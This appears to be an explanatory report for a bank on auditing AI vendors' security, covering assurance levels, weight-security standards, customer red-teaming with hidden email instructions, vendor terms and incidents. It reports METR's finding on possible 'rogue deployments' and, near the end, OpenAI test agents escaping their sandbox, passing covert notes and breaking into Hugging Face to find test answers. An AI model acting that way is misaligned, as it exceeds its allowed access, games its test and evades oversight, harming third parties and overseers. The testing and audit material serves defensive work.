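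At the lower two levels, an auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but must assume the company is broadly honest. The upper two levels are meant to catch deliberate deception. AAL-4 is based partly on how arms control treaties are verified, and the authors think the US and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. They call their cost figures very uncertain.

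Developers can fairly object that an auditor with this much access is also a security risk. The plan includes restrictions to reduce this risk that other industries already use, such as having auditors work on company premises or on monitored company devices. A more technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip where the auditor can run tests without seeing the model's weights or revealing the tests to the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

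### One claim at each level

Brundage and colleagues define their levels clearly enough to apply them to a claim such as "staff cannot read customer prompts without approval", though they don't do so themselves. The auditor first has to establish what the claim means. "Staff" may or may not include contractors, and a company might count a standing permission for its whole abuse-monitoring team as approval. "Cannot" also implies that something prevents staff from reading the prompts, which is a much stronger claim than that a rule forbids it.

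At AAL-1, the auditor would read the access policy, get a written statement from the company and interview whoever runs the approval system. API access to the model would hardly help, because the stored prompts are in databases behind the API. The auditor could conclude only that the company has a sensible rule and that nothing in its documents contradicts its account. The bank may already have a SOC 2 Type II report, for which an auditor may have tested a sample of real approvals. Such a test would be stronger evidence for this claim than an AAL-1 audit.

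An AAL-2 auditor would sample log entries in which an employee opened a prompt and look for the matching approvals. The auditor could also ask an employee without approval to try to open a test prompt, and could interview the support, engineering and abuse-monitoring teams separately.

The auditor's chance of finding a violation in the sample depends on how common violations are. Suppose 2% of reads had no approval and the auditor checks 100 reads chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one unapproved read is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only one read in 1,000 had no approval, the chance falls to about 10%, and the auditor would need to check roughly 3,000 reads to raise it to 95%. A modest sample is therefore likely to catch widespread violations but could easily miss a few by a single employee.

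At AAL-3 the auditor could do without the sample, because software would check every logged read against the list of approvals in real time. The software would also alert the auditor when someone gained new permissions. The auditor would trace every place where the company keeps prompts, since a read from a forgotten backup may leave no entry in the main log. The bank would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the monitoring.

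An AAL-4 auditor would require proof of that. This would include logs in which any alteration can be detected, and hardware-based proof that servers decrypt prompts only while running software that the auditors have inspected. Several independent teams would make unannounced visits, and employees could earn a reward for reporting a hidden copy. Few banks need this much certainty about their prompts. An AAL-2 audit of this claim would probably satisfy most of them, especially if the auditor disclosed the sample's size and which logs it came from.

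### How long a result lasts

Because a company can change its systems soon after an audit, Brundage and colleagues want different parts of the audit repeated at different intervals. Auditors would review areas that change slowly, such as governance and general security, once or twice a year. They would do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and automated tools would monitor the parts that change fastest, such as settings and the behavior of the API.

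Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, including the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone had reviewed the change. But nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change for an AI system. A new customer support contractor would certainly count for the claim about prompts.

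Another way to keep an audit's results current is to leave the auditor on site. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) mentions the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two inspectors full-time at every operating reactor.

### When the audited company pays

Companies usually pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. In its first standard, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations formed in December 2025, prohibits tying the fee to a favorable result. But an auditor on a fixed fee may still hope for next year's contract. AI auditors also need the company's permission to see its next model, so a harsh report could lose them access as well as income.

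Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and would require a waiting period before people move between the auditor and the company. Both rules are hard to apply because so few people have the skills. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety testing of frontier models, and many experts in the field own shares in the developers. They suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

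Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor could hardly stay below that share without other kinds of customers. For AAL-3, the paper says the money must come from someone other than the audited company, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, or businesses that use the models. It doesn't choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

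Insurers look promising because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. The paper cites an underwriting standard from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), the firm behind AIUC-1, as a sign that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. Two of the paper's authors work at AIUC, and AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* lists the company among AVERI's donors, so the paper's support is not independent evidence that the standard reduces losses. Insurance claims showing that certified companies lost less than similar uncertified companies would be much better evidence. An insurer that earns a premium from every company it certifies also has some reason to certify leniently.

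### RAND's security levels for model weights

An auditor also needs a standard to measure the company against. For protecting a model's weights, the usual one is a set of five security levels from RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal the weights, and defined each level by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

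| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders | Very limited access to the weights, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
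| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all networks, eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at SL3. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, so a developer that follows ordinary good practice could still be exposed to a dishonest employee.

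The hardware limit at SL4 works because weights are very large files. Copying out a terabyte at one megabyte per second takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Some experts thought this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate work. The experts agreed much more about SL1 and SL2 than about the higher levels.

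A review of customer data covers some of the same threats, including stolen passwords and outdated software. But it would rarely cover a rival who sends a model huge numbers of queries and trains a copy on the answers, or a foreign agency that gets its own candidate hired as an engineer. RAND also lists bribery, extortion, listening devices and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a computer. These methods could work against customer data too, but few attackers would go to that much trouble for one bank's prompts, while some might for a model's weights.

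RAND's levels cover only theft of the weights, so a developer could meet SL4 and still let every support worker read the bank's prompts. RAND also says that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a vendor that advertises "SL3" should explain who checked the claim and how.

Customers are unlikely to get SL5 soon. RAND judged it impossible in 2024, and Gekker and colleagues put the timeline at five years or more. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier laboratories and government partners, starts with the measures that need years of planning, such as building new facilities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the approach from weights to research know-how, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. Protecting that know-how matters a great deal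 to developers and governments but less to the bank, since a rival who learns a training method gains no access to the bank's data.

### Inside audits so far

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has done some of the best-documented work with inside access. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work. METR saw test results, information about how Anthropic used the models and descriptions of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. For a later review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

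The broadest exercise began in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says they also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. As part of this work, an outside tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a hostile model could evade its controls, according to Wiblin, in *Landmark new METR report*. One of the main conclusions, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

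METR's access seems to go beyond AAL-1 in places, since METR looked at how four companies monitor their own use of AI and not only at a single product. It probably falls short of AAL-2, which requires samples of logs, records of computing use and interviews across several departments. METR was investigating whether AI agents might cause harm on purpose, which is relevant to the bank's concerns about how models behave, but it was not trying to find out which employees can read customer prompts.

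METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public evidence that could appear in the published version, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Readers of the public version therefore cannot know what the companies held back. The developers have also given METR access and tokens (credit for running their models), which it uses for its research as well as its evaluations. None of this shows that METR softened its findings, and its conclusion about rogue deployments is unflattering to the companies.

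Other outside testers have had less access. In late 2025, Google gave them at most black-box access to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not name them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). OpenAI published excerpts from testers' reports but had the final say on what went into its system cards. By July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised OpenAI's external testing as strong and urged Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit.

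AVERI won't fill the gap alone. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become a regular auditor. The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. By the paper's estimates, that would pay for at most seven AAL-2 audits if AVERI spent the money on nothing else.

### One audit for many customers

Gekker and colleagues write that companies deploying other firms' AI systems "cannot reliably assess upstream providers' security postures". This is expert judgment, not a measurement. The more than 20 leaders and specialists who contributed to the agenda ranked better methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, but not among the ten most cost-effective priorities. Three of the authors work at Irregular, which sells security assessments to frontier developers and, as the paper discloses,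 could profit from the paper's recommendations. But the statement fits what the bank has found so far with questionnaires and audit reports.

One solution is for many customers to rely on the same deep review. If 500 customers split the cost of a $1 million audit, each pays $2,000, while 500 separate audits of the same depth would cost $500 million. No developer would let 500 teams into its systems, and a small bank has too little bargaining power to get even one team in. A shared audit would give the bank findings that otherwise only the largest customers might be able to get. Brundage and colleagues add that careful developers would benefit, because buyers could distinguish them from competitors that make the same claims but spend less on security.

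When customers all rely on one shared audit, a mistake in it affects every one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a deep audit misses a serious weakness one time in five. If 500 customers each ran an independent audit, about 400 would find the weakness and press the vendor to fix it, which would also protect the other 100. With a single shared audit, there is a one-in-five chance that all 500 would miss it and nobody would press for a fix.

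Outside AI, investors in Enron and Wirecard all relied on the same audited accounts, and the auditors failed to stop either fraud. Brundage and colleagues also warn of an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. A bank that stopped doing its own security checks on a vendor because the vendor had passed a shared audit would make the same mistake.

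However, the objection assumes that customers would otherwise do independent reviews, and most don't. They read the same SOC 2 report, so they already share one auditor's errors, and that auditor may never have looked at how the company protects its weights. A deeper shared audit would be a clear improvement. Customers could also pay for a second auditor, which would cost each of them $4,000. If the two auditors made independent errors, the chance of missing the weakness would fall from 20% with one auditor to 4% with both. For their errors to be independent, the second team would have to choose its own samples and interviews.

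Brundage and colleagues also want a body to inspect the auditors, modeled on the board that the US created for financial auditors after Enron. It could repeat some audits with a new team and withdraw the credentials of firms that did poor work. Gekker and colleagues call for research into whether different assessors reach the same conclusions about a company, and whether companies that score well later have fewer incidents. This research is needed to replace the invented one-in-five figure with a real one.

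Customers would probably see only the summary that the plan gives outsiders, which covers the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. Under the plan, the full report goes to the company's board and executives and sometimes to regulators. The bank should read the scope first, because that is where the auditor is supposed to list anything the audit left out and why, including anything the company refused to show.

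## Tests that customers run themselves

Even a good shared audit would cover only the vendor's systems. It couldn't show whether the bank's assistant has too many permissions, or whether it would obey an instruction hidden in a customer's email. The bank can test both without inside access to the vendor, and vendors expect it to. Anthropic's terms for sales to the US government require customers to judge whether the model's outputs suit their use. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, make customers responsible for overseeing the AI agents they use and for what those agents do on their behalf.

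The bank should run these tests on a copy of the assistant that holds only invented customer records, because a tester who extracted real ones would cause a data breach.

### Breaking into the bank's own software

In a penetration test, hired testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The bank gives them whatever a real attacker could easily get, such as an ordinary customer's login, and perhaps the source code to save time. The testers look for mistakes in the software that connects the model to the bank's records and email. For example, a programmer may have left the secret key for the vendor's API in the code of a web page, where any visitor could copy it and use the bank's account with the vendor.

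The bank should define failure before the test starts. The system fails if a tester reads a record that the login shouldn't reach, gets hold of a key, or takes an action that should need approval. The testers have to stop at the vendor's API because the bank can't authorize an attack on someone else's servers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* permits security testing on systems that the customer owns or operates, or whose owner has agreed. The bank will therefore learn nothing from this test about the vendor's servers, employees or backups.

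### Planting invented records

Testers can look for leaks by planting records of invented customers, each with an account number that appears nowhere else. They put these records everywhere the assistant gets information, including the database, uploaded files and the chat itself. Then they search for the numbers in places where they shouldn't appear, such as another customer's chat, an outgoing email or a log that the whole support team can read. The records can also include a web address that nobody has any reason to visit. If the address gets a visit, some person or program has read the record and followed the link.

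Planted records work well inside the bank's systems but poorly beyond them. An auditor inside the vendor could search its databases for a planted record, but the bank can only wait for one to turn up. If a later model produced one of the planted account numbers, that would be strong evidence that the vendor had trained on the bank's data. The bank would learn very little if no model ever did, because a model may not memorize a number it saw once in training.

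### Sending the assistant hostile messages

The bank's red-teamers should attack the finished assistant, with the bank's instructions, filters and permissions in place. They hide commands in emails and attachments, pretend to be other customers, or spread one request over several innocent-looking messages. Testing the model alone would be easier, but it would miss the bank's own mistakes and count some failures that the bank's filters would have stopped.

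The testers should judge the assistant by what it did, so they need to check the logs as well as the reply. An assistant that sends the records has failed badly, even if it then writes a polite refusal. If it agrees to send them but lacks permission, it has caused no harm, although the bank should know that only the permissions stopped it. The testers also need to send plenty of harmless messages, because an assistant that refuses everything would withstand every attack but be useless.

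When an attack fails, the bank usually can't tell why. The vendor's filter may have blocked the message before it reached the model, in which case a change to the filter could let the same attack succeed.

### Assuming that the model will fail

In the most dependable test, which hardly involves the model, staff log in with the assistant's credentials and try everything a hijacked assistant might try, such as exporting the customer table or emailing an outside address. The system fails if a forbidden action succeeds, if an action leaves no entry in the log, or if nobody reads an alert promptly.

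The results are easier to interpret than those of red-teaming, because the database either accepts a command from the assistant's login or rejects it. Customers also have good reason to plan for a model that obeys the wrong person, since Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. But this test can't catch harm that the assistant does within its permissions. For example, an assistant that is allowed to read out a customer's balance might read it out to an impostor.

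### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the bank draws 300 questions at random from last year's customer emails, changes the names, and finds that none of the assistant's answers contains another customer's details. If the assistant's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%.

If an assistant leaks nothing in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. An assistant with a failure rate above 1% would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't show that. If the assistant answers a million questions a year, the result is still compatible with about 10,000 leaks.

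| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

When no trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives a good estimate of the bound, provided there are at least about 30 trials. With one failure in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%. If the bank's engineers fix the bad answer, they need new questions for the retest, because they have adjusted the assistant to pass the old ones.

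The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers write ten questions and reword each of them 30 times, they have 300 trials. But if all the versions of a question tend to pass or fail together, the test is closer to ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26%.

### Why attackers break the calculation

The 300 questions were a fair sample of what ordinary customers ask, but nobody can sample future attacks the same way, because attackers look for messages that work and then keep sending them.

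Suppose one in 10,000 ways of wording a hidden instruction gets past the assistant. A test with 300 random wordings has only a 3% chance of including one that works, so the bank will probably find no problem. An attacker who finds a working version will use it every time, and nearly all of those emails will succeed. The attacker can look for one in private by opening an account with the same vendor and trying thousands of versions on the same model.

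Attackers can also improve their odds by resending a message, because a model can respond differently to the same message each time. If an email succeeds once in 200 tries on average, an attacker who sends it 200 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The upper bound is therefore useful for accidents, such as mixing up two customers, but nearly meaningless for deliberate attacks. For attacks, the effort the testers needed is more informative. "Two experienced testers spent five days each and got in once" gives the bank's executives a rough idea of which attackers to worry about. The bank can make the test harder for the assistant to pass by showing the testers its instructions and filters, which a real attacker would have to guess.

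### Testing again when the model changes

The bank's results describe the model on the day of the test. A hosted model runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can change the filters, the hidden instructions or the model itself while keeping the same name. In the May 2025 version of its standard business agreement, OpenAI promises to notify customers only if an update "materially reduces" the service's functionality. An update that made the model easier to trick would arguably not meet that condition.

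Customers may also end that agreement if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures, but they must give notice within five business days of the update. A customer who didn't hear about the change in that time would lose the right. The version OpenAI sells to the US government, approved in April 2026, is more sensible because the five days start when the customer becomes aware of the update.

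The bank can watch for unannounced changes by running a small automatic test every night. Suppose an update raises the share of hidden instructions that succeed from 0.1% to 2%. With 50 trials a night, the bank would have about a 95% chance of seeing a failure within three nights. If nothing had changed, it would still get a false alarm about once every three weeks, which is tolerable.

After an announced update, the bank should repeat the full set of tests and compare the totals. A rise from three failures in 300 tests to nine in 300 could be chance. If the failure rate hadn't changed, at least nine of the 12 failures would still fall in the second run about 7% of the time, so the bank should run more trials before it blames the update. It should also mix in new tests, since the old ones have passed through the vendor's servers and the vendor may have fixed those exact cases. The results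 can show only that the model's behavior has changed, so the bank will have to ask the vendor why.

Tests of a preview version, which some customers get before general release, go out of date even faster. OpenAI offers previews "as-is" and doesn't warrant that customers' content will be secure in them. Its business agreement also states that the previews haven't been through the same security measures and auditing as the finished services. The bank should keep real customer data out of them.

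### What the vendors' terms allow

The bank needs to read the vendor's terms before it sends any hostile messages. Anthropic's policy prohibits customers from bypassing its guardrails "without prior authorization", and it lists jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. The policy also allows people to test the security of their own systems. A bank that tests its own assistant by hiding instructions in emails seems to fall under both rules. The purpose is legitimate, but the bank should get written permission that covers the dates, the accounts and the kinds of attack.

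The bank's lawyers should also check the policy again before each round of tests. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, has captured five versions, the latest dated November 12, 2026. Anthropic's commercial terms change less often, and the June 2025 version was still in place in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

OpenAI's business agreement has stricter written terms. Customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" or try to extract the model, and the clause contains no exception for authorized testing. Breaches can be expensive, because the agreement normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but not when a customer violates these restrictions. The government version contains the same restrictions and the same exception to the liability protection.

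The bank can also lose its access by testing. Anthropic may throttle, suspend or terminate an account if it suspects a violation, and a thousand hostile emails in one night could easily look like an attack. A separate test account would help protect the live service, but the bank should tell the vendor about it, because Anthropic also prohibits creating multiple accounts to avoid detection. The check with the assistant's own credentials avoids most of these problems, since nobody has to trick the model.

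Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, give narrower permission than many people assume:

- Anthropic's public program covers its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, which people can report to a separate email address.
- Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* looks for universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that work on almost any forbidden request. Anthropic has opened another channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model.
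- OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* comes closest to the bank's worries, because it accepts cases in which an outsider's text reliably hijacks a user's agent or makes it leak data. Jailbreaks are out of scope, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, although OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms.
- OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) admitted only accepted applicants, who could test one model in one desktop product. It offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to all five of its biology safety questions.

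These programs look for flaws in the vendors' products, so the bank would not learn from them that it had given its own assistant too many permissions.

### When safeguards distort the test

A vendor's safeguards can also change what the bank is testing. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. As a precaution, Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests and ambiguous ones, such as requests to find security vulnerabilities, which is roughly what the bank wants to use a model for. The bank could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards, but it would then have to rerun its tests.

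Since July, when Anthropic blocks a Fable 5 request, it has notified the user and sent the request to Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model. An automatic test that ignores the notice will record Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. If Opus 4.8 answered 40 of the bank's 300 questions, the bank has 260 trials of Fable 5, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.15%. The larger problem is that those 40 questions were probably the most sensitive. The bank should record which model gave each answer and report the two sets of results separately.

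### When one customer's finding affects the others

*Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (Tech Times, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon researchers found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 and that Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury secretary about it. Anthropic confirms the finding but says only that the government "became aware" of Amazon's report. Fable 5 was suspended for all users until July 1, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it admits flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

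A bank that had never tested Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have seen its bug-fixing assistant refuse more work than before. Any tests a bank had run in June would also have been out of date. Amazon is not a typical customer, since it invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. A mid-sized bank with the same finding would probably have sent it to a bug bounty program and waited. But all customers share the same hosted model, so fixing one customer's problem can easily create a different problem for another.

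Anthropic disputes how serious the weakness was. It tried the cases from Amazon's report on other models and found that several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but every tester should make the same kind of comparison. If the bank finds that an attack works on its assistant, it should try the attack on a rival's model before it switches vendors.

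Anthropic's account of Amazon's test omits the number of attempts and the share that succeeded, so other customers can't learn much from it. Published customer tests that include those figures are hard to find, perhaps partly because of contracts. OpenAI's agreement, for example, bars both sides from making public statements about the relationship without written permission, and a published test would usually reveal that the tester is a customer.

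A common way to describe findings would help a little, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. But these scores would be a poor way for the bank to rank its own problems. A hidden instruction that makes the assistant email out customer records could be the bank's worst finding of the year, yet it would score low on the first measure because forwarding an email takes no special ability.

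## Security incidents at AI companies and what the checks missed

The bank's tests of its own assistant stop at the vendor's API, but most of what can go wrong at a vendor happens behind it. Past incidents offer a rough way to judge the other checks. For each incident, a reviewer can find the weakness and ask whether a questionnaire, an audit report or an inside audit would have revealed it beforehand.

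| Route | Case | What was exposed | How customers learned | Check that might have revealed the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier | Mixpanel, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and account IDs of some OpenAI users | Direct notices and a blog post | Asking what data each supplier holds |
| Outside supplier | TanStack, May 2026 | Some credentials in OpenAI's source code | Blog post | Inspecting a sample of staff devices |
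| Outside supplier | Cathedral, October 2026 | Anthropic's salary details and internal chats, some customers' business contacts | Press reports | A penetration test that includes purchased software |
| Leaked access | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Press reports | Trying to reach the model with a contractor's login |
| Insider | Recorder at OpenAI, September 2026 | Possibly, talks in an executive meeting room | Press reports | Searching rooms and reviewing who enters them |
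| Vendor's own agents | OpenAI's tests, July 2026 | Hugging Face's credentials, private code and some data | Blog post | Trying to break out of the test environment |
| Vendor's own agents | Anthropic's tests, found in July 2026 | Systems at three outside organizations | Blog post | Checking the test machines for internet access |

No vendor in these cases has reported that anyone read customers' prompts or the model's answers. That is good news for the bank, but most of the evidence comes from the vendors themselves.

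### Suppliers that hold some of the data

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used the website where API customers manage their accounts. Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing attack on November 8, 2025, according to *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack* (Paganini, 2025). The next day, the company learned that an attacker had exported a dataset. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what the dataset may have contained: names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account IDs. The dataset contained no chats, passwords or API keys.

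Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but didn't share the affected data until November 25. OpenAI published its statement a day later, began notifying customers directly, and dropped Mixpanel. OpenAI warned customers to expect phishing emails, since an attacker who knows a customer's name and account ID can write a convincing one.

A reviewer could have caught part of this with a questionnaire that asked which suppliers receive customer data, and which data. The answers could have shown that an analytics company held names and email addresses. The reviewer could then have asked why it needed them, since counting page visits doesn't require a name. The reviewer couldn't have predicted from any form that the phishing would work, but the attackers would have had less to steal if the analytics company hadn't held that data.

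In May 2026, attackers put malicious code into TanStack, a free software library that many programmers use. The malicious code reached two OpenAI employees' devices and stole a small number of credentials from the company's source code, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had reached customer data. But the affected source code held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced them, and Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps by June 12.

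After an earlier incident, OpenAI had started to roll out settings that would have blocked the download, but the two devices hadn't received them yet. OpenAI could have truthfully answered yes to a questionnaire that asked whether it restricts the software packages its staff install. An auditor who asked what share of devices had the new settings would have found that some didn't.

### The dispute over Cathedral

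In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to government and business, told Anthropic that its researchers had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral's founders are former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents found a way in through third-party business software in under 12 hours.

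The AI startup Cathedral said it broke into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours. The fullest account of both sides is *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post story on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). Cathedral's researchers saw meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack chats about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they had reached limited parts of its sales, HR and IT systems, which held some customer and partner business contacts, and basic user account records. It said they hadn't reached customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, its AI code or its weights.

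Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the incident was. Cathedral's draft report described a severe mismatch between new attack methods and the defenses around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had found no sign of anyone else using the same flaws.

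Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, but Anthropic says Cathedral didn't fully follow the program's rules or disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Both statements could be true, because a researcher can look at very little data and still leave something out of the report. Settling the matter would require comparing Cathedral's report with Anthropic's access logs.

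The most useful opinion comes from someone outside the dispute, because each company has an interest in its own version. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that every company struggles to control outside software that connects to its systems, but that Anthropic could have done better.

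Anthropic said in its defense that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software and failed. This matters to the bank because a penetration test by Cathedral limited to that software would have come back clean, and a customer might have read the result as a finding about the whole company. A reviewer who receives a penetration test summary should therefore check whether the testers were also allowed to attack purchased software. The bug bounty did find the weakness, although the vendor and the researchers later argued about it in public.

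### How strangers reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected companies because of its hacking ability. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. They had used the model regularly since then and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof, according to The Next Web.

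One member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was located online, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. They based the guess on information about Anthropic's past naming habits, which hackers had stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware adds that the Mercor breach had come through LiteLLM, an open-source tool. A customer who asked Anthropic about its suppliers might have heard of Mercor, but would probably not have learned which tools Mercor used.

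Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and that it had no evidence the access had spread beyond that environment. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for attacks. Nobody reported a leak of customer data or model weights, so the main danger to the bank was that strangers had a powerful hacking tool.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He may be right about the general risk, but the reported route ran through a contractor of Anthropic, not an approved company, so stricter vetting of those companies would not have closed it. An inside auditor could easily have tested for this weakness by logging in as a contractor who had no approval to use Mythos Preview and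 trying to reach it. If the only obstacle was not knowing the address, the auditor would have got in at once.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Good controls against outsiders do little to stop an employee who already has access to the building. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI believes someone installed it around September 28. Police arrested one of the company's engineers on October 9, according to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the recorder was meant to capture sensitive discussions about OpenAI's technology. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November.

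RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes listening devices, but few customers' security reviews cover them. An audit of physical security could show how often OpenAI searches its meeting rooms and whether anyone reviews their entry records. The complaint says the engineer had no authority to take part in meetings in that room.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In the most serious of the seven incidents, AI models carried out the attack on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by giving them difficult exercises in isolated virtual computers, with some of the usual safeguards off. Running as agents, the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

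OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why the agents tried so hard. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those tasks rarely gave up. They found a way to leave each other notes on a server meant to supply them with software, then used flaws in that server to reach the internet. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

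The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI says its own customers' data and services were unaffected.

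OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- **Late May:** An internal team sees an agent leaving notes and reaching the internet when it shouldn't.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test but decide not to stop the test.
- **July 5:** After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over the software server. They rebuild it, and testing resumes on July 7. The leaders of the response don't know the significance of the notes.
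- **July 11 to 13:** Agents break into Hugging Face.
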